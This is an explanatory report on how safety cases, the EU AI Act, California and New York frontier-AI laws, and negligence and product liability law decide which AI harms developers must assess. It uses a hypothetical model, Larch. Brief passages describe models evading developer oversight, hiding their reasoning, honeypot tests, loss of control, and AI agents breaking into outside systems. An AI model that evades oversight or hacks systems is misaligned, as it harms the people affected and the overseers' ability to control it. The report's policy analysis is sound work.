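| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Yes, because the developer chooses the test setting |
| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Yes, against stated kinds of thief |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes, if Larch lacks the ability; otherwise only for a planned release with stated safeguards |
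| 4 | A user commits fraud | Barely, since Larch can clearly write a scam email and nobody has a good estimate of the total harm |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | Partly, for the developer's own chat service, with little evidence until people use it |
| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | No, unless the bank's plans are already known |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | No |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Yes, if the developer includes environmental harm in its claim |

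Harm 1 is the easiest to cover. The developer decides which computers the agent can reach, what permissions it has and who is watching, so it can describe the environment as precisely as the warehouse engineers did. A defence safety case is also partly meant to show that tests and trials are themselves safe. Emissions fit fairly well too, since the defence guidance recommends combining safety and environmental reports where useful.

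The bank's loan application needs its own safety case. When a military system contains parts with separate safety cases, engineers following the guidance reconcile those cases with the one for the whole system. For Larch, the bank would have to compare the developer's assumptions with its own plans. If the developer had assumed that a person would review every important decision, but the bank planned to reject applicants automatically, the bank would know before any customer applied that it couldn't rely on the developer's case.

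## Which harms must developers assess under the EU AI Act and US state laws?

If Larch's developer is large enough and does business in the EU or California, the law requires it to assess some harms, though nobody requires it to write a safety case. The EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks" since August 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) will apply from 1 January 2027.

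### What counts as a systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines a systemic risk in one long sentence, and each phrase in it excludes some harms.

The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act defines these as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this excludes any harm that a much older model could cause just as easily, however common the harm is. For example, it would exclude scam emails written by Larch.

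The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the model's reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act doesn't set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

Finally, the impact must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the companies and products that build on the model. A flaw in Larch that turns up in hundreds of applications would meet this condition, but one bank's careless use of a sound model would not.

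The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a hundred times the number used as a rule of thumb for calling a model general-purpose. The experts who led drafting of the EU's detailed guidance assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models.

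### From the training run to the market

That guidance is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign the Code agree to follow it, and other developers must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Signatories assess a model throughout its life. During development they run lighter evaluations, which can be automated, at trigger points they choose and justify in advance. A trigger point might be a date, an amount of computing power, a new group of users or a new tool. Larch's developer could test the model during training each time the computing power used doubled, then again when staff first got access and when engineers connected it to a web browser. These trigger points are similar to the checkpoints that Anthropic dropped from its policy in February 2026.

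A full assessment must take place at least before the developer places the model on the market. It begins with four risks that every signatory has to consider, even if it thinks its own model is harmless:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
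- Harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

For each of these, the developer must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. So a signatory needs tiers for hacking and manipulation. Anthropic's scaling policy lacks a tier for hacking, and of the four policies compared earlier, only Google DeepMind's had one for manipulation.

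The developer must then search for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include public mental health, discrimination, privacy, the environment, economic security and animal welfare. This list is far longer than any in the companies' scaling policies. But the developer keeps only the risks that meet the three parts of the legal definition, and it applies that test itself, so a developer that wanted a short list could rule out almost everything it found.

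For every risk that remains, the developer writes scenarios and models the steps that could lead to the harm. One scenario for Larch might begin with a user who gets past its filters and asks why an experiment with a pathogen failed. The developer would then work out what else the user would need and where someone could stop them. SaferAI studied twelve company frameworks and found very little of this risk modelling. The developer also has to estimate how probable and severe the harm is, although a word such as "moderate" is enough.

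The developer can proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin for testing mistakes and failed safeguards. It gives its reasons in a Model Report, which the EU's AI Office normally receives by the time the model goes on the market. As in a good safety case, the developer must include the foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report first, so this is a much weaker check than the permit the oil company needed at Horse Hill.

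Assessment continues after release. Developers might collect complaints, pay people to report flaws, or look for signs of misuse on public forums and in known malware. They generally have to give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. A company should send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months if its most capable model has changed.

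### The systems a model may join

The chapter applies to models, not finished products. However, one of its recitals (the statements of principle at the start) extends the assessment, "as reasonably foreseeable", to the system around the model, other software the model may become part of, and the computing power available when people use it.

These details can change a model's capabilities. A version of Larch that only answers questions can't buy laboratory equipment, but the same weights connected to a browser and a payment card might be able to. More computing power could let it work on a problem for days. Larch's developer sells access to companies that build agents, so it can foresee both possibilities without knowing who the customers will be.

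This partly solves the problem of lacking an intended use. The developer needs to name only the kinds of system that people are likely to build around Larch, not a purpose for the model itself. It must explain its assumptions about these systems in the Model Report, and update the report if a material change in how people use the model undermines its argument. The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case would have welcomed such a rule, since DeepMind had mainly tested the model without a system built around it.

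The recital doesn't bring every foreseeable use into the assessment, however. Larch's developer can easily foresee that banks will use the model for loan decisions, but it has to examine that use only if it creates a systemic risk. (Courts also ask what was reasonably foreseeable, but they do so to decide who should pay for a harm.)

### When the duties begin and when they pass to someone else

The Commission counts a model's lifecycle from the start of pre-training, so the duties don't cover planning, even though a developer may decide at that stage which biological data to leave out.

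Another company that modifies the model can become a provider with its own duties. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If Larch took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, a company that used more than 10^25 operations to retrain it would normally become a provider.

Much smaller changes can be dangerous, because training a model to ignore its safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that computing power. Someone who did this to a downloadable copy of Larch would use far less than the one-third threshold. The Code partly addresses this problem, as it calls for the original developer to make safeguards robust enough to withstand such retraining, taking into account how it plans to release the model.

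### California's definition of catastrophe

Governor Newsom signed California's frontier model law on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

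The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of three things:

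- It provides "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or commits what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second item, oddly, seems to exclude attacks that a person supervises. Suppose a criminal directs Larch, step by step, through an attack that shuts down a city's hospitals and kills 60 people. That attack doesn't seem to meet the definition, but it probably would if the criminal had told Larch to attack the hospitals and then left it unsupervised. The EU's Code covers both cases because its test is whether a model makes large attacks easier, whoever directs them.

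The law also excludes three kinds of risk. Two are harm from lawful activity by the federal government and harm caused by a model together with other software, if the model didn't materially contribute. The third and most important is risk from information that the public could already find "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model, the law's term for a general-purpose model. Whether this covers the information Larch provides about pathogens depends largely on how a court would read that phrase. A developer could argue that all of it is in published papers, but a user with a failed experiment wants to know which of a thousand papers explains the failure, and a library doesn't provide that advice in a similar form.

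A loss in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage. The law also doesn't explain what makes an incident "single". If copies of Larch stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 businesses over a month, the losses would total $2 billion, but it isn't clear whether the law would count the thefts as one incident or 200,000.

California requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it sets capability thresholds and protects unreleased weights. The developer must review its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time it releases a model, it must also publish the model's intended uses and a summary of the assessments. It can do this in a system card, a type of document that began as voluntary and now has some legal force.

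The law doesn't set a minimum standard for the framework, so the state can fine a company for breaking its own commitments but not for committing to too little. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### The clause New York removed

New York's legislature replaced its original, stricter law before it took effect. The original text, the New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined "critical harm" as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or serious criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. The law would have banned a developer from deploying a model if doing so would create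 an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

It also had a clause about intervening actors, which neither California's law nor New York's replacement contains. If another person inflicted the harm, it would count as a result of the developer's activities only if three conditions held:

- Those activities were "a substantial factor" in causing it.
- The person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of them.
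- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, better security or safety measures.

A user might make a biological weapon with Larch's help. The first condition would probably hold if the help was substantial, and the third would probably hold if a filter could have blocked that help. The second is much harder to meet, because few people would call a terrorist attack a probable result of releasing Larch, though it may be a foreseeable one. The law named biological weapons as one of its main concerns, yet this condition might have excluded most attacks that used them, since a human would nearly always carry them out. *Finch* raised a similar difficulty, because the British regulations covered only "likely" effects.

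The replacement, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), avoids this problem by adopting California's definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states also require identical frameworks and transparency reports. A developer can still argue that another person was responsible for a particular harm, which may help in a dispute after an attack but doesn't excuse the developer from assessing the risk beforehand.

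The change also made the law weaker. It removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The original would have required developers to report stolen weights or a model acting without a user's request, if the event was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Under the replacement, theft of the weights must be reported only if it results in death or injury. However, the new text lets a state office make further rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) confirms the start date of 1 January 2027.

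### Models that outsiders never see

The three regimes differ on models that a company uses but hasn't released. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) compares the regimes and proposes one kind of report that would satisfy all three.

The American laws explicitly require a large developer's framework to cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential, so the public might never learn about a model like Anthropic's Model 2 from them.

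Delaney and colleagues find the EU's position "less clear-cut". The AI Act requires developers to address systemic risks from the development and use of a model, but doesn't specify whether use inside the company counts. The Code provides better evidence that it does, because its definition of "use" includes use by the developer, it requires protection against insiders, and it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk. The Model Report must also describe how the company has used the model in developing or checking other models. But the report is due only when a model goes on the market, so a company that never released a model might never have to write one.

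The guide recommends a new report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. It covers the means, motive and opportunity for a model to misbehave by itself and for an employee to misuse or steal one.

For a misbehaving model, evidence of means includes its skill at AI research and at reasoning without revealing its thoughts. Evidence of motive could come from "honeypot" tests, which give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. Opportunity depends on the model's permissions and on who monitors it. For an employee, the company would report how much more help the internal model gives than public ones, how it vets staff, and how many people have each level of access. The guide suggests sending the part about employees to regulators confidentially, because it could help a thief.

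The guide also counts staff use of a public model as internal use if their version has extra abilities or fewer filters. It doesn't cover unintentional mistakes, such as faulty code from a model given a task beyond its abilities, so a company would need to examine those separately.

| | EU Act and Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
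| Size of harm | "Significant impact", with no figure | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Same as California |
| Internal use | Arguably covered | Covered, with regular summaries to the state | Covered, with regular summaries to the state |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
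| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Enforceable from | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be €600 million. A company that size could pay California's maximum hundreds of times without much difficulty.

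### Enforcement and the threat of federal law

The EU's duties had existed for a year when the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Code's lead drafters had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100.

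The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models that pose systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By then OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know that their model was involved. But OpenAI had never released the main model in the Hugging Face incident, and the Act is least clear about unreleased models.

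The Commission has since taken a firmer tone. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that a spokesman said in September that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter urging the EU to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what the companies declare.

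In the United States, a federal law could override the state laws, and California's expressly gives way if one does. A House draft in June would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, but barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at AI model development (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A Senate draft went further in both directions. It would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the elections, although a federal standard could follow.

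### Who assesses the common harms?

Such high thresholds leave out the harms people are most likely to suffer. Under California's definition, a model could contribute to one suicide a week for a year without posing a catastrophic risk, because no single incident would involve more than 50 people. The EU's definition has no such figure, but a harm that older models cause just as easily may still fail its first test.

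Defenders of these thresholds can reply that other laws deal with the common harms. Fraud and lending discrimination were illegal long before Larch. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that some states are focusing on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. California's law also states that its duties add to those under other laws, so complying with it doesn't exempt a developer from the others. A company that had to report 50 kinds of harm might also pay too little attention to the worst one.

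The reply is a good reason to keep these laws narrow, but a law can govern a harm without requiring anyone to assess it in advance. Fraud law punishes the fraudster afterwards, and doesn't require Larch's developer to assess how useful the model is for fraud. Lending law applies mainly to the bank, which can't see the training data. The EU plans to make some deployers assess effects on people's rights under Article 27, but only from December 2027. In the United States, the Senate draft would override some of the laws that the reply relies on.

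### The eight harms under each law

New York's definition of catastrophic risk matches California's, so one column covers both states. The EU entries are less certain because they depend heavily on how a developer applies the definition of systemic risk.

| | Harm | EU Act and Code | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test agent damages a stranger's computers | Probably, as evidence about loss of control and cyberattacks | Only if the damage could reach the threshold |
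| 2 | Someone steals the weights | Yes, unless a more capable model is already free to download | Yes, through the required security practices |
| 3 | A user gets serious help towards a biological weapon | Yes, always | Yes, unless similar information is already public |
| 4 | A user commits fraud | Probably not, since older models can do it too | No, because a person is in charge |
| 5 | Long chats harm a vulnerable user | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health | No |
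| 6 | The bank makes biased loan decisions | Probably not for one bank | No |
| 7 | An occupation loses jobs | Possibly, as a risk to economic security | No |
| 8 | Training causes emissions | Probably not, though developers must document energy use | No |

Job losses meet almost none of the criteria discussed so far, but they fit the EU's definition well. They could depend on the abilities of the most advanced models, affect the whole market and spread through thousands of businesses. A developer that took the open search seriously would struggle to explain leaving them out.

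## How do courts decide which harms a developer should have foreseen?

New York's legislators dropped their clause about intervening actors, but judges apply similar rules whenever an injured person sues. The usual claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, the rules come mostly from past judgments and differ between states. Someone who sued Larch's developer would have to prove five things:

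- The developer owed them a duty to take care.
- It breached that duty by acting carelessly.
- The carelessness in fact led to the harm.
- The connection was close enough for the law to count it, which lawyers call proximate cause.
- They suffered an injury.

American courts consider foreseeability under duty, breach and proximate cause, as Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, explains.

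### Duty, breach and proximate cause

The judge decides whether there was a duty, so a claim can fail before a jury hears it. Courts in Oregon effectively presume at this stage that the harm was foreseeable. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska also start from a presumption in the injured person's favour, but strong policy reasons can defeat it. Judges in New York look closely at the facts, including the relationship between the two sides and how the risk arose. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage and leave it to the jury. A claim over an injury involving Larch might therefore reach a jury in Oregon but not in New York.

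The jury normally decides whether a defendant breached their duty of care. Jurors consider how likely and how severe the foreseeable harm was, and what precautions the defendant could have taken. They must judge this by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. The exact injury doesn't have to be foreseeable. Abungu borrows an example from legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drink the same amount and drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They were equally careless because they exposed other people to the same dangers.

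The actual injury matters more for proximate cause. A claim can fail here if the injury was of an unexpected type, came about through a strange chain of events, or happened to someone the defendant had no reason to think was at risk.

### One fire, two answers

The best-known American case on foreseeability is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Co.* (1928). A railway guard in New York tried to help a running man board a train and dislodged his parcel, which contained fireworks. They exploded, and a set of scales fell on Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away. New York's highest court rejected her claim. Judge Cardozo held that the railway owed a duty only to people it could foreseeably endanger, and that Palsgraf wasn't one of them. Judge Andrews, dissenting, thought that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large, and that foreseeability should be considered as part of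 proximate cause.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends heavily on how the accident is described. A railway can foresee that a careless push might hurt someone on the platform, but not that it might set off fireworks and knock over some scales.

The *Wagon Mound* cases show the same problem. In 1951 the crew of the ship *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where people were welding. The wharf's manager stopped the work but let it resume after being advised that it was safe. Molten metal then set fire to cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

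The wharf's owner sued, and the case reached the Privy Council in London, which at the time heard final appeals from Australia. The trial judge had found that the defendants could not reasonably have known this oil would burn on water. They could have foreseen that it would foul the wharf, as it did. In 1961 the Privy Council held that fire was a different kind of damage from fouling, so the defendants weren't liable for the fire damage. The owner would probably have won if the judges had described the harm as "damage to a wharf from spilled oil".

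The owners of two ships damaged in the same fire also sued, and in 1966 they won. They had produced better evidence, and the court accepted that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small risk of fire. The wharf's owner had good reason not to argue this, because its own welders had started the fire, and under the law at the time, sharing the blame could have defeated its whole claim.

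Lawyers can redescribe an AI accident in the same way. In one of Abungu's hypothetical cases, a hospital lets an AI agent schedule its operations, and a heart patient dies after the agent wrongly gives him a low priority. If the agent ran on Larch, there would be at least three ways to describe the harm:

- Larch misread one unusual field in this hospital's database and moved a heart patient down the list.
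- An agent that schedules operations made a patient wait too long.
- An autonomous agent malfunctioned and injured someone.

The developer could truthfully say that nobody foresaw the first. It could foresee the second if it knew that hospitals used Larch in this way. Any developer of agents can foresee the third, even without knowing who its customers are. A court that insists on a specific description of the harm therefore makes it very hard for victims to win when the model has no intended use.

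### What is a precaution worth?

A developer isn't liable for every harm it could foresee, only for those it should have done more to prevent. Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. A precaution is owed if

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, then B should be compared with the reduction in P × L.

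Suppose Larch has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a biological attack costing $50 billion. The expected loss is $5 million. A filter that halved the chance would save $2.5 million on average, so a developer that refused to spend $2 million on it would be careless. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the same filter would save only $250,000, and the developer could reasonably do without it. Nobody knows the probability well enough to tell which case applies.

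The formula gives the same weight to common, smaller losses. If 50,000 people would each lose $200 to fraud involving Larch, the total loss would be $10 million. A fraud filter that stopped 40% of this would save $4 million, so it would be worth spending $3 million on it. But negligence law usually doesn't compensate people for purely financial losses.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic, and some scholars think they shouldn't. Abungu cites Gregory Keating, who argues that people should have to prevent physical harm as far as they reasonably can, even where a cost-benefit analysis would allow less. But judges do roughly weigh risks against the burden of preventing them. In the second *Wagon Mound* case, the owners of the damaged ships won partly because the *Wagon Mound*'s crew could have stopped the leak at no expense, so they weren't justified in ignoring even a small risk of fire. This reasoning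 suits the biological weapon much better than the test in *Finch*, which required an effect to be likely.

### When someone else commits the crime

In most of the worst cases, a criminal would use Larch to cause the harm. Courts used to be very reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. In a 1910 Kentucky case, *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad Co.*, a railway tank car came off the rails and leaked petrol into a street, and a man struck a match. The court held that the railway could be liable if he had started the fire by accident, but not if he had started it on purpose, because the railway had no reason to expect a crime.

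However, a crime doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A hotel that gives a guest's room key to a stranger can't blame the burglar, since keeping burglars out is one of the main reasons to be careful with keys. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), young offenders on an island escaped at night, allegedly while the officers supervising them were in bed, then took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable, because boys trying to leave an island are very likely to take a boat. Lord Reid thought an intervening act had to be "very likely" for the defendant to be liable, which is close to the condition New York's legislators removed.

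The same distinction applies to Larch. If its developer leaves out a filter against biological weapons and someone uses Larch to make one, that is the harm the filter was meant to prevent. Likewise, if the developer protects the weights badly and someone steals them, the theft is what better protection was meant to prevent. But suppose the developer's carelessness leads Larch to give a wrong cooking temperature for chicken, and a user who spots the mistake serves the chicken to an enemy on purpose. The developer should have worried about accidental food poisoning, so a court might well hold only the user responsible for the deliberate poisoning.

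A widow is suing OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. She also disputes OpenAI's free-speech defence (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known depends on defining the harm narrowly. It may not have foreseen this gunman's plan, but it could hardly say that it never imagined a user planning violence.

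### How much should the law change?

Legal scholars disagree about whether these rules are adequate for AI. Maarten Herbosch, whose view Abungu summarises, thinks they need only small refinements. On his account, it is enough that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the category of harm, but someone still has to choose the category. Matthew van der Merwe and colleagues point out that it isn't clear how courts will decide whether an AI injury was foreseeable, so two judges could disagree about the same accident. Herbosch could correctly answer that courts faced this problem long before AI, but that doesn't help a developer that has to decide now what to test.

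Gabriel Weil would remove some of the uncertainty by having courts find proximate cause if a developer could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if nobody could have predicted the particular harm. The obvious objection is that any harm is foreseeable if the risk is described broadly enough. Several AI executives have warned publicly that AI could destroy civilisation, and almost any accident looks foreseeable by comparison. This objection need not defeat Weil's approach, because the victim would still have to prove that the developer was careless. But the outcome would depend much more on breach, where a jury has to compare the cost of a precaution with a probability that nobody knows.

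Abungu wants to change the duty stage, because that is where a judge can end a case early. Under this proposal, courts would accept as foreseeable any personal injury that an autonomous agent causes through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The hospital patient's family would pass this stage without showing that anyone could have predicted the scheduling error. The developer could still argue to a jury that it had been careful, or that this particular harm was too remote.

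Abungu's main reason is that developers choose models that are hard to understand. They could use simpler methods, such as decision trees or written rules, whose workings people can follow. They use large neural networks because those perform better, so they shouldn't escape liability on the grounds that nobody can predict what such networks will do.

This argument is weaker for a model like Larch. A bank can sort loan applications with a decision tree, but nobody knows how to build a decision tree that converses, writes software and operates a computer. Larch's developer therefore had no transparent alternative, and could only choose whether to build Larch at all. Abungu can reply that the company still made a choice and expects to profit from it, but that is closer to an argument for strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The proposal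 is also limited to personal injury, so it wouldn't help a stranger whose files a test agent had deleted, or someone the bank had wrongly refused a loan.

Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argued in June 2026 that negligence is still the best basis for AI liability because it can cover careless conduct that other rules miss, such as poor security for a model's weights or risky use inside the company. He would extend it to some financial and emotional harm when a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it, such as theft or deceit. But he warns that liability can also discourage developers from testing their models, because a worrying result creates evidence against them. Since society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, he concludes that governments urgently need to have independent experts examine these models in advance.

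In a negligence case, a jury considers what the developer *should* have known, not just what it knew. This standard works for dangers that the whole industry already tests for. If Larch's developer skipped the usual tests for help with biological weapons, the jury could see from other companies' system cards what it should have done. The standard works less well for a new kind of danger that only someone with access to the model could discover, because outsiders have nothing to compare the developer's conduct with.

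### Is a chatbot a product?

Injured people can also bring a product liability claim, arguing that they were harmed by a product that was defective because of a manufacturing fault, a dangerous design or a missing warning. These claims concern the state of the product more than the maker's conduct, so they can avoid some arguments about what the maker foresaw. But in many American states, courts decide whether a design was defective partly by comparing it with a safer alternative, which involves much of Judge Hand's reasoning.

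The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after using Character A.I., an app for talking to invented characters. She alleged that he had become addicted to it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress (Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025)).

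The judge treated the app as a product as long as the alleged defect was in its design, not in its ideas or expression, as the law firm Winston & Strawn explains. She also doubted that a language model's output was speech, and wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". According to Futurism, product claims could also go ahead against Google and the app's founders. That matters for a developer like Larch's because Google didn't run the app.

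The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so Garcia's lawyers never had to prove any of this at trial. No jury decided whether the death was foreseeable, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Plaintiffs in lawsuits over social media addiction attack the design of the platforms, not what other users posted (Ulmer, Phillips and Walton, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026). Design and expression are harder to separate in a chatbot, whose design largely consists of how it chooses its words. In May 2026, Google made a related argument in a lawsuit brought by a father over his son's suicide after using its Gemini chatbot, saying that a chatbot's changing outputs aren't suitable for product liability (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026).

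Courts will have many chances to decide this question. Victims and their families brought seven product liability suits against OpenAI in November 2025 alone (Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). By July 2026, one judge in San Francisco had about two dozen claims that ChatGPT had led people to harm, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). The same month, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over false statements by its Bard chatbot, including accusations of sexual assault. The judge called the case "a new frontier for defamation law" (Claims Journal (2026)). Like the decision in *Garcia*, hers only lets the case continue, so it doesn't establish that Google is liable.

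The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The company's liability isn't reduced when a third party's act also contributed to the damage.

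Foreseeability still matters, because a court judges safety partly by how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. A company also normally has a defence if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the company's control. This test is objective, so a developer can't use the defence just because it never ran the relevant experiment.

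The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so Larch's developer could be responsible for an injury involving another company's app. But the directive doesn't cover discrimination, so the bank's rejected customers would have to rely on other laws.

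### Careless training, later injury

Suppose Larch's developer decides in 2026 not to filter its training data, releases the model in 2027, and someone is injured in 2028. The victim can't sue for damages until 2028, but the careless act was in 2026. The jury would have to work out what a reasonable developer would have known then, perhaps from emails, test results and minutes about the training run. A damages suit therefore lets a jury examine training decisions closely, but only after it is too late to change them.

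The prospect of being sued may still make developers more careful. This works best for harms that a company can afford to pay for. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the developer is worth $100 billion. The expected loss to society is $100 million, but the developer can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $10 million. A $30 million precaution that prevented the disaster would be worth taking under the Hand formula, but the developer would save money by refusing.

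Insurance may not fill the gap. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the plaintiffs cite Anthropic's November 2026 warning to investors that an AI catastrophe could be so large that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

### A lawsuit to stop the next model

Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, filed that complaint in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). This is a very different kind of case because they are asking for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, so they don't have to wait for the catastrophe they fear.

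The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- Having AI systems repeatedly improve themselves.
- Developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across most fields.
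- Deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks.
- Deploying systems that hack other people's computers.
- Deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which traditionally means something that interferes with the health or property of a whole community, such as a factory's fumes.

Foreseeability may be the easiest part of the plaintiffs' case. They cite recent incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, and they quote the defendants' leaders at length. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, which makes it hard for the company to call such a danger unforeseeable.

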